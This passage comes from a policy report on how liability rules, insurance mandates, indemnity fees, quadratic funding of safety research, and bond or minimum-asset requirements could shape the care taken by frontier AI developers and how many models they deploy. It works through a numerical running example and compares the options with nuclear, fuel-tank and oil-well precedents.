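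Friedman also argues that any remaining moral hazard is less harmful when it falls on rivals than when it falls on the public, because rivals can act to reduce it. This is persuasive if rivals can see how one another operate, but developers guard their methods closely. The earlier example of nuclear plant owners suggests that shared exposure can also give an industry a reason to conceal failures.

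#### How the liability rule changes the scheme

The choice between negligence and strict liability would affect what rivals tried to control. Under negligence, they would want to know whether a developer met the standard of care, but not how many models it released. Under strict liability, they would also pay for accidents that care could not prevent, so they would want the developer to deploy less.

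Limiting competitors' releases also benefits developers commercially, because it leaves more customers for everyone else. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust review but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption for shared tests or audits would be fairly safe, but one that let developers decide together how much each could release would be much harder to defend.

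The scheme can raise the limit on what victims collect, but not by much for the largest harms. The combined value of the four large companies is a little over twice Alphabet's alone, and half the cost of the pandemic. Because their share prices could fall together, the real increase would probably be smaller. A demand for hundreds of billions of dollars could also bankrupt the weaker contributors. The scheme could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

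### Paying the state in advance

A proposal that Trout published in 2024 and revised in 2025 would require developers to join a government indemnity programme. Each developer would pay fees that matched the catastrophic risk it was running, and the government would cover harms that nobody else could insure.

For the developer with a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion of uncollectable harm, the fee would be $1 billion. The developer can pay that in advance, even though it cannot pay $10 trillion after a catastrophe. The $200 million safeguard would halve the fee, saving $500 million, so the developer would buy it. A developer that could not afford its fee would not be allowed to release the model.

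Because developers pay the fee before any harm occurs, the method works even for catastrophes that give no warning or leave no survivors, though someone must put a price on those outcomes. If the state is likely to step in after a disaster, developers already have a form of free insurance, and the fee explicitly charges them for it.

Like an activity tax, the fee would correct the level of deployment under either liability rule. A country could therefore keep negligence for ordinary accidents and use fees for uninsurable ones. Strict liability would still limit deployment more than negligence when the developer could afford to cover the remaining risk.

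#### Asking experts for the probability

Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, because they know the most about their own models. But developers want low fees. If a developer persuaded the panel that its risk was 0.005% instead of 0.01%, it would save $500 million.

The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that a risk is above 1 in 10,000, but the group expected only 20% to say so. In the simplest version, those who gave that answer score log(30/20), which is positive, and the rest score log(70/80), which is negative.

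Experts do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group does. The expert's honest answer is therefore the one most likely to turn out more common than the group predicted.

The reward would have to be large to outweigh a $500 million saving, and developers might agree to give the same low answer. The programme could reduce both problems by giving most of the weight to independent experts' answers, but it would then make less use of what the developers know. Rivals could supply some of that knowledge, although they might exaggerate a competitor's risk.

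Experts who answer honestly can also be wrong. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or higher. A fee based on the higher answers would be at least five times as large as one based on the median. These estimates concern AI in general, so the panel would also have to divide the risk among companies and models. At 5%, the expected cost of even a $16 trillion catastrophe is $800 billion, more than half of OpenAI's value.

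Trout argues that developers would at least learn from the survey which risks to reduce to lower their fees. That depends on whether experts can see the improvement. If they cannot, as with the attentive reading of outputs in the earlier example, the fee would still discourage deployment but would do little to encourage care.

#### Using the fees for safety research

Trout recommends spending part of the money on safety research through quadratic financing, a way of matching private contributions. Developers contribute to the projects they choose, and the fund adds more money to those with several backers. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project would get $40 million if one developer gave $40 million, but $160 million if four developers gave $10 million each.

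This could pay for the $300 million research project in the earlier example, which would save each of the four rivals $150 million but which none would fund alone. If each gave $18.75 million, the fund would add $225 million and the project could go ahead. If one developer withheld its contribution, the fund would add only about $169 million, the project would not go ahead, and that developer would lose its own $150 million benefit.

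The formula is easy to exploit if developers can disguise who is contributing. A company that split a $40 million contribution equally among four subsidiaries would receive the same $120 million in matching funds as four independent companies. The programme would therefore have to treat each corporate group as one contributor and watch for developers that agreed to back one another's favourite projects.

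## What liability insurance does to care and deployment

Liability insurance can give a developer a reason to take care even if it could never pay damages in full, because it pays the premium before any accident happens. This works only if the policy covers much of the possible harm and costs less when the developer is safer. If the premium is fixed, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take care. Developers with too few assets would not choose to buy enough cover. In late 2026, insurers also offered too little cover to change most of the choices in the running example.

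### Why a developer that cannot pay buys so little cover

In Shavell's 1986 example, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not bear if uninsured. For a developer with $5 billion that might cause the $200 billion catastrophe, the share is 97.5%.

Suppose insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay in claims. With the comprehensive safety programme, a policy covering the full $200 billion would cost $200 million, bringing the developer's total cost to $400 million. Under strict liability without insurance, the developer can run the basic programme at a total cost of $60 million, including the expected loss of its assets. It therefore does not insure.

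A smaller policy would not help the owners either. With $20 billion of cover, the developer would still owe $180 billion after the catastrophe and lose everything, so only the victims would benefit from the policy.

A developer that dislikes risk might insure if it had enough to protect. With full cover it keeps *A* − *ph* for certain, where *A* is its assets, *p* the probability of the accident and *h* the harm. Without cover, it keeps *A* if nothing happens and loses everything otherwise. If the value it places on wealth rises with the square root of wealth, it insures when

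√(*A* − *ph*) > (1 − *p*)√*A*,

which means that *A* must be greater than *h*/(2 − *p*). For the $200 billion catastrophe, that is about $100 billion. Shavell proves that everyone who dislikes risk has some threshold of this kind. A developer's threshold is probably higher, because shareholders can spread their money across many companies and so have less reason to fear one company's losses.

Developers insure against smaller claims that they would otherwise pay themselves. Trout reports that general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of selling to large companies.

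Negligence creates less demand for insurance than strict liability. In Shavell's model, nobody buys cover under negligence, because taking due care removes all liability and costs less than insuring against carelessness. People would have a reason to buy cover if courts made mistakes. If courts wrongly found careful developers negligent 10% of the time, full cover for a developer with the comprehensive programme would cost $20 million under negligence, compared with $200 million under strict liability.

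### What compulsory insurance changes

A government can require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or release a model. This requirement depends on a liability rule, because an insurer pays only what its client legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) criticise the report for suggesting that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear their own costs.

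Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, analysed the most common kind of mandate, under which a party's cover and remaining assets must together reach a stated sum, *z*. He shows that anyone short of that sum buys only the minimum cover required. If the insurer can observe care and price it, the party then minimises

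*x* + *p*(*x*)*z*,

so it takes as much care as if it owned *z*.

The table applies this to the strictly liable developer with $5 billion in assets and shows its expected total costs in millions of dollars. The developer holds the $20 billion policy in addition to its own assets, which it would still lose in a catastrophe. For simplicity, the figures in the column for that policy ignore the premium's effect on those assets.

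| Safety programme | No insurance | $20 billion of cover, care observed | Full cover, care observed | Full cover, fixed premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 60 | 260 | 2,010 | 4,010 |
| Advanced | 75 | 175 | 1,050 | 4,050 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 225 | 400 | 4,200 |
| **Cheapest choice** | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | None |

If the developer has full cover and the insurer observes its care, moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme costs $150 million and reduces the premium by $800 million. With $20 billion of cover, the same move reduces the premium by only $80 million and the expected loss of the developer's own assets by $20 million, so the developer stops at the advanced programme. It prefers the advanced programme to the basic one only with more than $3 billion of cover, and the comprehensive programme to the advanced one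 only with more than $32.5 billion.

The last column shows moral hazard, the fall in an insured party's care when someone else bears its losses. A fully insured developer gains nothing by spending on safety, because the insurer covers the harm and cannot observe care when it sets the premium. The insurer expects this and charges $4 billion, the expected harm without precautions. Without insurance, the developer would have chosen the basic programme, so this policy doubles the expected harm from each deployment.

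A fixed premium weakens a developer's incentive to take care by less when the policy is small, because the developer still has its own assets to lose. Shavell points out that paying the premium does weaken the incentive slightly, since money paid to an insurer is no longer at stake. A fixed $200 million premium on the $20 billion policy would leave the developer with $4.8 billion to lose, and it would still choose the basic programme.

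Insurers do not have to measure care perfectly, because a developer with full cover would choose the comprehensive programme as long as the premium reflected more than 18.75% of each change in expected harm. But the insurer has to be able to see the relevant precautions. Shavell's example is a nuclear plant whose insurer can confirm that safety devices are in place but may not be able to tell how well the operators are trained. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer had bought monitoring software, but it would struggle to judge how attentively staff read the alerts.

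Partial cover also adds little incentive to take precautions that limit the damage. In the earlier example, a $20 million shutdown system would reduce the harm from $200 billion to $50 billion. Under the basic programme, this would cut the premium for full cover by $1.5 billion, but it would not cut the premium for a $20 billion policy, because the insurer would pay the full $20 billion in either case.

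### How premiums affect deployment

A premium also makes each deployment more expensive. The next table shows the five possible deployments again, assuming that the developer insures each one separately. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Insurance | Deployments made | Safety programme | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Basic | −7,700 |
| $20 billion, fixed premium | 4 | Basic | −5,790 |
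| $20 billion, care observed | 4 | Advanced | −1,950 |
| Full cover, care observed | 3 | Comprehensive | 750 |
| Full cover, fixed premium | 0 | None | 0 |

Full cover with observed care leads to the same three deployments that a solvent developer would make under strict liability.

Full cover at a fixed premium of $4 billion amounts to a ban, because no deployment earns that much. In this example, a ban is better than partial cover because deployments with too little care do more harm than good. But the ban also prevents the three deployments that would be worthwhile under the comprehensive programme.

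The ban depends on the insurer getting the price right. Suppose it charged $200 million per deployment for full cover because it wrongly assumed the developer would use the comprehensive programme. The developer would make four deployments and take no precautions. The insurer would collect $800 million and expect to pay $16 billion in claims.

Shavell warns that a mandate can prevent worthwhile activity if people cannot afford the premium in advance. He considers this less of a problem for firms, which can borrow against future earnings. A start-up with $50 million could not pay $200 million to insure the customer-service agent, but investors might lend it the money because the agent would earn $450 million. He also finds that mandates are usually undesirable when the people at risk are the firm's own customers, whom the market already partly protects.

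Under negligence, full insurance also leads the developer to choose the comprehensive programme, provided that the insurer observes care and courts require that programme. The insurer expects no claims against a careful developer, so it charges nothing. But the developer then also deploys the biology assistant, as a solvent one would. Insurance can therefore correct the effect of limited assets on care under either rule, but the premium covers the harm that remains despite care only under strict liability.

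### When insurers reduce harm on balance

In a 2025 article, Trout examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard their policies create. He argues that this depends on how distorted a firm's incentives are without insurance, and on whether insurers have the means and motive to correct them. He expects little benefit for small, frequent harms to customers, because market pressure and ordinary liability already encourage care. He sees the most potential for insurance in rare catastrophes that harm third parties.

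An earlier example shows why insurance can be harmful for small risks. A solvent developer under strict liability would spend $12 million on a monitoring system that reduces expected harm from minor cyberattacks from $20 million to $4 million. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would not. The insurer could make the developer pay part of each claim, but the developer would have to pay more than 75% for the system to be worth buying, which would leave the policy covering less than a quarter of each claim.

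Trout argues that insurance against catastrophes can improve the choices even of developers that could pay the damages. Founders of technology companies tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose a solvent developer thinks the $200 billion catastrophe is a tenth as likely as it is. It would expect the comprehensive programme to prevent $80 million, instead of $800 million, more harm than the advanced one, so it would choose the advanced programme.

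An accurately priced $20 billion policy would be just enough to change that decision, but a $2 billion policy would not. With the larger policy, the comprehensive programme would reduce the developer's premium by $80 million and save it an expected $72 million on harm it would have to pay for itself. The total saving of $152 million slightly exceeds the programme's extra cost of $150 million.

This assumes that the insurer estimates the risk better than the developer does. The case studies in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, give some support for that when insurers know what they are covering. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000 years. But insurers failed to foresee the scale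 of the September 11 attacks or the business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and an unfamiliar AI catastrophe could surprise them too.

Trout finds that specialised insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) are usually better at preventing losses. An insurer that covers a whole industry has more reason to fund safety research, because competitors cannot take clients whose risks it has paid to reduce.

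Liability insurers can cut their costs by preventing harm or by helping clients avoid paying for it. Trout thinks strict liability encourages prevention because it leaves less to argue about in court. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, since research that raised the standard of due care could expose its clients to more claims. The insurer would help careless clients meet the existing standard but would have less reason to improve on it. This indirect advantage of strict liability grows as insurers become more influential.

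Trout's historical example is workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and other social changes may account for part of that fall.

### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout opposes a broad insurance mandate with limits of about $100 million because he expects insurers to spread their attention over many clients, exclude the worst risks and learn the right price only as claims come in. He would instead require only the leading developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear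 weapons.

Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that could benefit from a larger insurance market. He completed the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

In the running example, $2 billion of cover would not change the choice of the developer with $5 billion. Even if the insurer could observe the developer's care, the basic programme would cost the developer a total of $80 million and the advanced programme $85 million. The insurer could require the advanced programme as a condition of cover, but this would save the insurer only $10 million in expected claims. Trout describes $2 billion as a minimum. At that level, his mandate would have to work mainly through inspections, safety conditions and shared research, because the premium would provide too little incentive.

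The premium might also be high for reasons unrelated to the developer's care. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a policy of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of its limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. For a developer with a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, expected claims would account for only $2 million of that, and the rest would reflect the insurer's uncertainty and other costs. If every developer paid roughly the same amount, the premium would discourage small companies from entering the market without rewarding care or limiting how many models a large company deployed.

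Trout expects the ordinary insurance market to fail at coverage limits much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurers offer cover together through a joint underwriting association. He expects that an association would charge more than a mutual and do less to reduce risk.

Accurate premiums would not slow the race between three developers described earlier, because strict liability already made them take the harm into account and they still released early. A mutual insurer could require the same six-week delay of every developer it covers, so that none would fall behind the others by waiting. American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, though not from the ban on boycotts. It is doubtful that the exemption would cover an agreement on release dates, because such an agreement restricts competition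 in AI as well as insurance.

Trout would also bar developers from using pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. A captive keeps losses inside the corporate group, so it provides no outside check on overconfident managers, but it also creates little moral hazard if the company can pay. The case for banning captives is therefore strongest if an outside insurer would judge catastrophic risk better than the developer, and weaker if it would mostly charge more because it was uncertain.

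### The comparison with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because insurers have largely failed to improve cybersecurity. For years, companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers still assess many clients with questionnaires that don't show how well those clients have set up their security measures. They base premiums mainly on revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may pay no less.

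Insurers have also struggled to learn which precautions work. After an attack, they often supply a lawyer to manage the investigation, and the lawyer may keep the findings out of written records so that a plaintiff can't use them later. This leaves the insurer with less evidence about what went wrong.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar or perhaps worse problems with AI. The victim of a cyberattack may never know that the attacker used AI. Experts do not agree on the best safeguards. Many businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from many clients at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for visible and frequent accidents, such as driverless car crashes, which could give insurers plenty of data.

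Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says insurers' caution helped make this measure standard. For AI, insurers could hire experts to test a model's safeguards by attacking it.

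Trout also argues that insurers can price cyber risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough, but not that they prevented attacks. His stronger point is that premiums based on a company's size still discourage excessive activity, even if they do not reward care. In the running example, a fully insured developer whose premium depended only on its number of deployments would have a reason to deploy less, but would take no precautions on any deployment.

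Other critics object more broadly that tools such as deductibles and exclusions mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Trout accepts that this is often true when a client already had good reasons to take care. A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has much weaker reasons, so an insurer has more room to improve its care. An insurer with $2 billion at risk on one developer would also have more reason to inspect it than a cyber insurer has to inspect each of thousands of small clients. But the insurer would need to know which safeguards to look for, and the history of cyber insurance suggests that learning this could take many years.

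### Evidence from fuel tanks and cars

Leaking underground fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurance pricing affects care. American tank owners have to show that they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states set up funds that covered these costs without charging more for riskier tanks, whereas private insurers base premiums on features such as a tank's age and construction.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied underground fuel tank leaks at individual sites over 14 years, during which Michigan switched from a state fund to private insurance. They estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoiding more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage.

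The study supports the prediction that a premium linked to risk leads to more care than a flat charge. It compares two ways of covering the same losses, so it does not show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. Tanks are much easier to insure than AI models, because leaks are common enough to produce useful statistics and an inspector can check a tank's material and leak detector.

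Research on drivers fits the same pattern. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. He also cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

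The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, is the closest American precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. Since 2024, each large nuclear site has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, spread over several years. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion. Operators' liability is capped at the total, about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for any further harm.

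In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes and near misses, and victims could not sue anyone else. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Because only the developer could be sued, other companies' insurers would not need to reserve money for the same accident, so the industry could offer more cover.

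The two layers of nuclear cover create different incentives. The first comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds, so an operator has some financial reason to improve safety. In the second layer, an operator's contribution depends on how many reactors it owns, not on how careful it is. This gives owners a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up an inspection body. When one utility did not act on its warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

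According to Trout, serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, partly thanks to insurers. The insurers' contribution is hard to isolate because a federal agency also licenses and inspects every plant. The record is better evidence that insurers can work alongside strict regulation than that they can replace it.

The nuclear scheme would also need changes to suit AI, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Four developers would each have to contribute $3.75 billion to raise $15 billion.

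The cap may also allow too much activity. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without leading them to take more care, but society may need that reduction if a larger catastrophe is possible. If a careful deployment had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, its expected harm would be $1 billion. With a $200 billion cap, the developer's expected liability would be only $200 million. The state could charge the developer for the rest through indemnity fees.

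### Paying for the same injury twice

Insurance also provides an argument against strict liability for everyday injuries. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. When a company is strictly liable, its insurer pays for many of the same injuries, and customers pay for this through higher prices. He concludes that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer, because it would greatly increase the number of injuries covered twice.

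Suppose strict liability added $100 million a year to the damages that AI companies paid, and victims' own insurance already covered $60 million of those losses. Some of this double payment might disappear if health insurers could recover their money from the awards and lower their premiums. But lawyers and insurers would still charge for handling the claims. If those charges came to $60 million a year, strict liability would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $60 million a year of harm that negligence would not.

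The objection is persuasive for minor injuries to customers, who pay for both kinds of insurance. It is weaker for catastrophes that harm third parties. Many of those victims would not be customers, and their own policies might exclude the loss. The possible safety benefit is also much larger.

### The market for AI cover in late 2026

Many insurers were reducing their cover for AI in 2026. State insurance commissioners had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from policies (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover some claims, because American courts tend to read ambiguous terms in the policyholder's favour. But most commercial policies already exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many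 of the worst AI accidents.

A few specialists, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, have begun to sell insurance written for AI. Much of this business involves reassuring companies that want to buy AI products from young suppliers. It does little to cover a frontier developer against a catastrophe.

Frontier developers do not publish full details of their insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. By late 2026, $300 million was roughly two days' revenue for OpenAI. In January 2026, Trout wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could buy enough cover for the lawsuits they already faced.

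At Trout's estimated rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Even with a 1% annual chance of a claim for the full amount, the insurer would expect to pay only $3 million a year. A developer worth more than $1 trillion could easily bear a $300 million loss itself, so it has little reason to buy the policy unless its customers or the law require it.

Insurers could provide more cover if several shared the risk, but probably not enough for the largest harms. Trout estimates that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover, based on the largest policies for airlines and nuclear operators. All American property and liability insurers combined held about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, so a single $200 billion claim would use up 18% of it. Even if the developer with $5 billion could buy the full $20 billion at a fair price,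 it would need another $12.5 billion of cover before it would choose the comprehensive programme.

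## What bonds and minimum asset requirements do

If insurers cannot supply enough cover, a government can require developers to post a bond, hold a minimum value of assets, or pay investors to bear losses through a catastrophe bond. The first two can lead a developer to take care even when no outsider can judge its precautions, but they shut out companies that cannot raise the money. A catastrophe bond requires much less of the developer's own money, but it encourages care only if someone measures safety well.

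### Who pays, who loses and who watches

With a cash bond, the developer deposits money in advance and loses the deposit if it causes harm and does not pay for it. With a surety bond, another company guarantees the payment for an annual fee and can usually reclaim from the developer whatever it pays out. A minimum asset requirement requires the developer to own assets worth a stated amount but lets it keep and use them. A catastrophe bond raises money from investors, who earn a high return but lose their money if a stated disaster occurs.

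| Instrument | Who puts up the money | Who loses it | Who watches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | Developer | Developer | Nobody outside needs to |
| Surety bond | Surety, often holding the developer's collateral | Developer first, then surety | Surety, if its own money is at risk |
| Minimum asset requirement | Developer's owners | Developer's owners | The state, which checks assets but not safety |
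| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Investors | Investors and safety raters |

A surety bond can resemble a cash bond in practice, because the surety may demand collateral for the bond's full value, which leaves it little reason to inspect the company. *Direct Testimony of Trevor Gilstrap* (2025), which opposed higher bonds for New Mexico's oil and gas companies, reports that sureties typically demand collateral worth 50% to 100% of the bond and charge 2.5% to 3.5% of the bond's value a year.

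A cash bond also protects victims better than an asset requirement does, because the deposit is still available after an accident, while a developer's other assets may have lost their value or gone to other creditors.

### Shavell's comparison with compulsory insurance

Shavell's 2005 article on compulsory insurance also compares it with asset requirements, assuming that the state can check what people own but not how careful they are or how much they gain from the activity. If people's assets are fixed, an asset requirement doesn't make anyone more careful, but it helps by excluding those with the least to lose, who would take the least care and take part too readily. But companies can raise capital to meet the requirement, which gives them more to lose and therefore a reason to take more care.

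Shavell proves that some asset requirement is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The running example meets this condition, because the five deployments have an average gain of $470 million and an expected harm without precautions of $4 billion per deployment. But the best requirement in his model is always below the full harm. Someone whose assets would cover almost all of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding them prevents worthwhile activity and avoids little damage.

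Compulsory insurance allows people to take part in an activity if they can afford the premium but do not own enough to meet an asset requirement. If insurers can observe how much care the insured take, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. If insurers cannot observe this, either policy may do better, as two of Shavell's examples show. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

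In the first example, an accident would do $100 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening regardless of the precautions anyone takes, so the expected harm is $10 million. Two-thirds of companies would gain $5 million from the activity and the rest would gain $15 million, so only the second group should take part. An asset requirement of $50 million deters the first group, because each company risks an expected loss of $5 million. But it also excludes every company in the second group that owns less than $50 million. A requirement to buy full insurance, which costs $10 million, also deters the first group but lets in any company from the second group with at least $10 million.

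In the second example, half the companies have $20 million in assets and half have $50 million. Within each half, some would gain $5 million and others $13 million. Spending $2.49 million on care cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 15% to 10%. With an asset requirement of $50 million, only the richer companies can take part, and they take care because it reduces their expected losses by $2.5 million.

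Insurance does worse here if insurers cannot observe care. The poorer companies take part without taking care, causing $15 million of expected harm for a gain of at most $13 million. The state could drive them out by requiring more than about $86.7 million of cover and assets combined. But the richer companies would then have to buy so much cover that they would have only about $46.3 million left to lose after paying the premium. Care would save them $2.32 million, less than it costs, so they would stop taking it.

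For AI, the choice between requiring insurance and requiring assets therefore depends on how well insurers can judge a developer's precautions, and the record of cyber insurance gives reason to doubt their judgment. An asset requirement avoids that problem only while the developer's own money is at risk. If the developer insured its assets at a fixed premium, its incentive to take precautions would disappear. Shavell notes that governments sometimes forbid insurance for this reason, as they do for criminal fines.

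### Precautions that limit the damage

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed this assumption so that care reduces the size of the harm instead. As an earlier section noted, a strictly liable company then takes either full care or none. Kim and Koh show that it takes full care only if its assets are at least

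*h*(*x*\*) + *x*\*/*p*,

where *x*\* is the best level of spending on care, *h*(*x*\*) is the harm that remains after that spending and *p* is the fixed probability of an accident.

The $20 million shutdown system from earlier sections, which reduces an accident's harm from $200 billion to $50 billion, is this kind of precaution. Under the basic safety programme, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident, the developer buys the system only if it has at least $52 billion in assets. A developer with $50 billion would lose everything in an accident with or without the system, so it would save the $20 million. An asset requirement equal to the harm a careful company would cause is therefore too low.

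Kim and Koh also find that the best policy can be to exclude every company that would not take full care, which is never true in Shavell's model. In the example, a developer with less than $52 billion causes $2 billion of expected harm per deployment, which exceeds the gain from any of the five deployments, so a regulator should exclude it. A developer with $52 billion would buy the system and make only the two most valuable deployments, both of which benefit society.

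Insurance could help a poorer developer qualify if the law let developers count cover towards the $52 billion. The developer with $5 billion would need about $47.5 billion of cover, which is more than anyone sells, and a fair premium would be about $475 million. With that cover, it would have a reason to install the shutdown system even if the insurer could not check whether it had, because limiting the damage to $50 billion would leave the developer with $2 billion after an accident.

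### A requirement for frontier developers

To make a developer choose the comprehensive programme, the requirement must reach the threshold found earlier, which is $37.5 billion under strict liability, or $30 billion under negligence if a careless developer pays for every accident. The table shows what the developer with $5 billion would do under strict liability if it raised enough capital to meet each requirement. The last column is in millions of dollars and excludes the cost of raising the capital.

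| Assets required | Safety programme | Deployments | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 5 | −7,700 |
| $20 billion | Advanced | 4 | −1,950 |
| $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | 4 | 650 |
| $100 billion | Comprehensive | 3 | 750 |

A requirement of $37.5 billion corrects the developer's level of care, but the developer still deploys the biology assistant because it counts only $37.5 million of the $200 million of residual harm. A requirement of $100 billion would stop that deployment under strict liability. Under negligence, no requirement, however large, would stop it, because a careful developer owes no damages.

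The leading developers are worth far more than any of these amounts, so a requirement would mainly affect smaller developers and thinly funded subsidiaries. To reach subsidiaries, the law would have to count only the assets of the company that would owe the damages, not its parent's.

A start-up that wanted to offer only the customer-service agent would earn $212.5 million after paying for the comprehensive programme and allowing for the risk of losing the required $37.5 billion in assets. But if holding that much capital cost it 1% a year more than the capital earned, the requirement would cost about $375 million a year. The start-up would stay out, and society would lose the agent's net benefit of $50 million. With full insurance and an insurer that could observe its care accurately, the start-up would enter, because it would gain $450 million at a total cost of $400 million. A surety bond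 would not help, because at the New Mexico rates a $37.5 billion bond would require at least $18.75 billion of collateral and cost over $900 million a year.

A regulator could reduce this loss by basing each company's asset requirement on the most harm its model could do. A company whose model could do at most $1 billion of harm never needs more than $1 billion to pay for it. But the regulator would then have to estimate how dangerous each model was, and a rule based only on assets is appealing partly because it avoids such estimates.

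Excluding smaller developers would also leave the market to a few rich ones. Having fewer competitors might reduce the pressure to race, but the requirement would not affect the race among the leaders. Customers would probably pay more, and fewer companies would be looking for safer ways to build models.

Open release raises a further problem because other people modify and run the published weights. If the requirement covered only the original developer, many of those users would still be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Extending it to them would stop nearly all of them from using the model and prevent most of the outside research that open release makes possible. Universities and non-profit groups could not publish a frontier model unless someone with enough assets agreed to cover their liability.

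After an open release, a state would find it hard to decide when to return the developer's cash bond. It can return an oil company's bond once the company has sealed its wells, but a developer cannot recall published weights. The state would have to keep the money indefinitely or choose a date after which victims could no longer draw on it.

### The Texas bond requirement

The best evidence on bonds comes from oil and gas wells in Texas. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak into groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, it leaves an orphan well for the state to deal with.

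The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002) describes how operators avoided this cost. Some paid $100 a year to postpone plugging an inactive well. Companies also sold declining wells to operators with lower costs and less money, and a few buyers stripped the equipment from idle wells, sold it and went out of business. Texas already had bonds, but an operator with no significant violations for four years could pay a $100 fee instead of posting one.

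A law passed in 2001 required almost every operator to post a bond. Operators could choose an individual bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or a blanket bond of $25,000, $50,000 or $250,000, depending on how many wells they had. They could also provide cash or a bank's letter of credit. Until September 2004, some could instead pay a non-refundable fee, usually 12.5% of the bond. The state began enforcing the rule in March 2002, as each operator's annual licence came up for renewal.

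Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare the output of operators that already had bonds with that of operators that did not yet need them, which was possible because renewal months varied. Sureties did some of the monitoring, since they based premiums on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

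Many of the smallest operators left the industry when the rule took effect. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that 14.9% of all operators left that year, up from 9.2% the year before. Among the smallest fifth, each earning less than about $27,000 a year, the share rose from 16.5% to 28.3%. Among the largest fifth, it barely changed, at about 7%. Exits fell to 5.5% the following year, which suggests that the rule drove out weak companies at once instead of causing a lasting decline.

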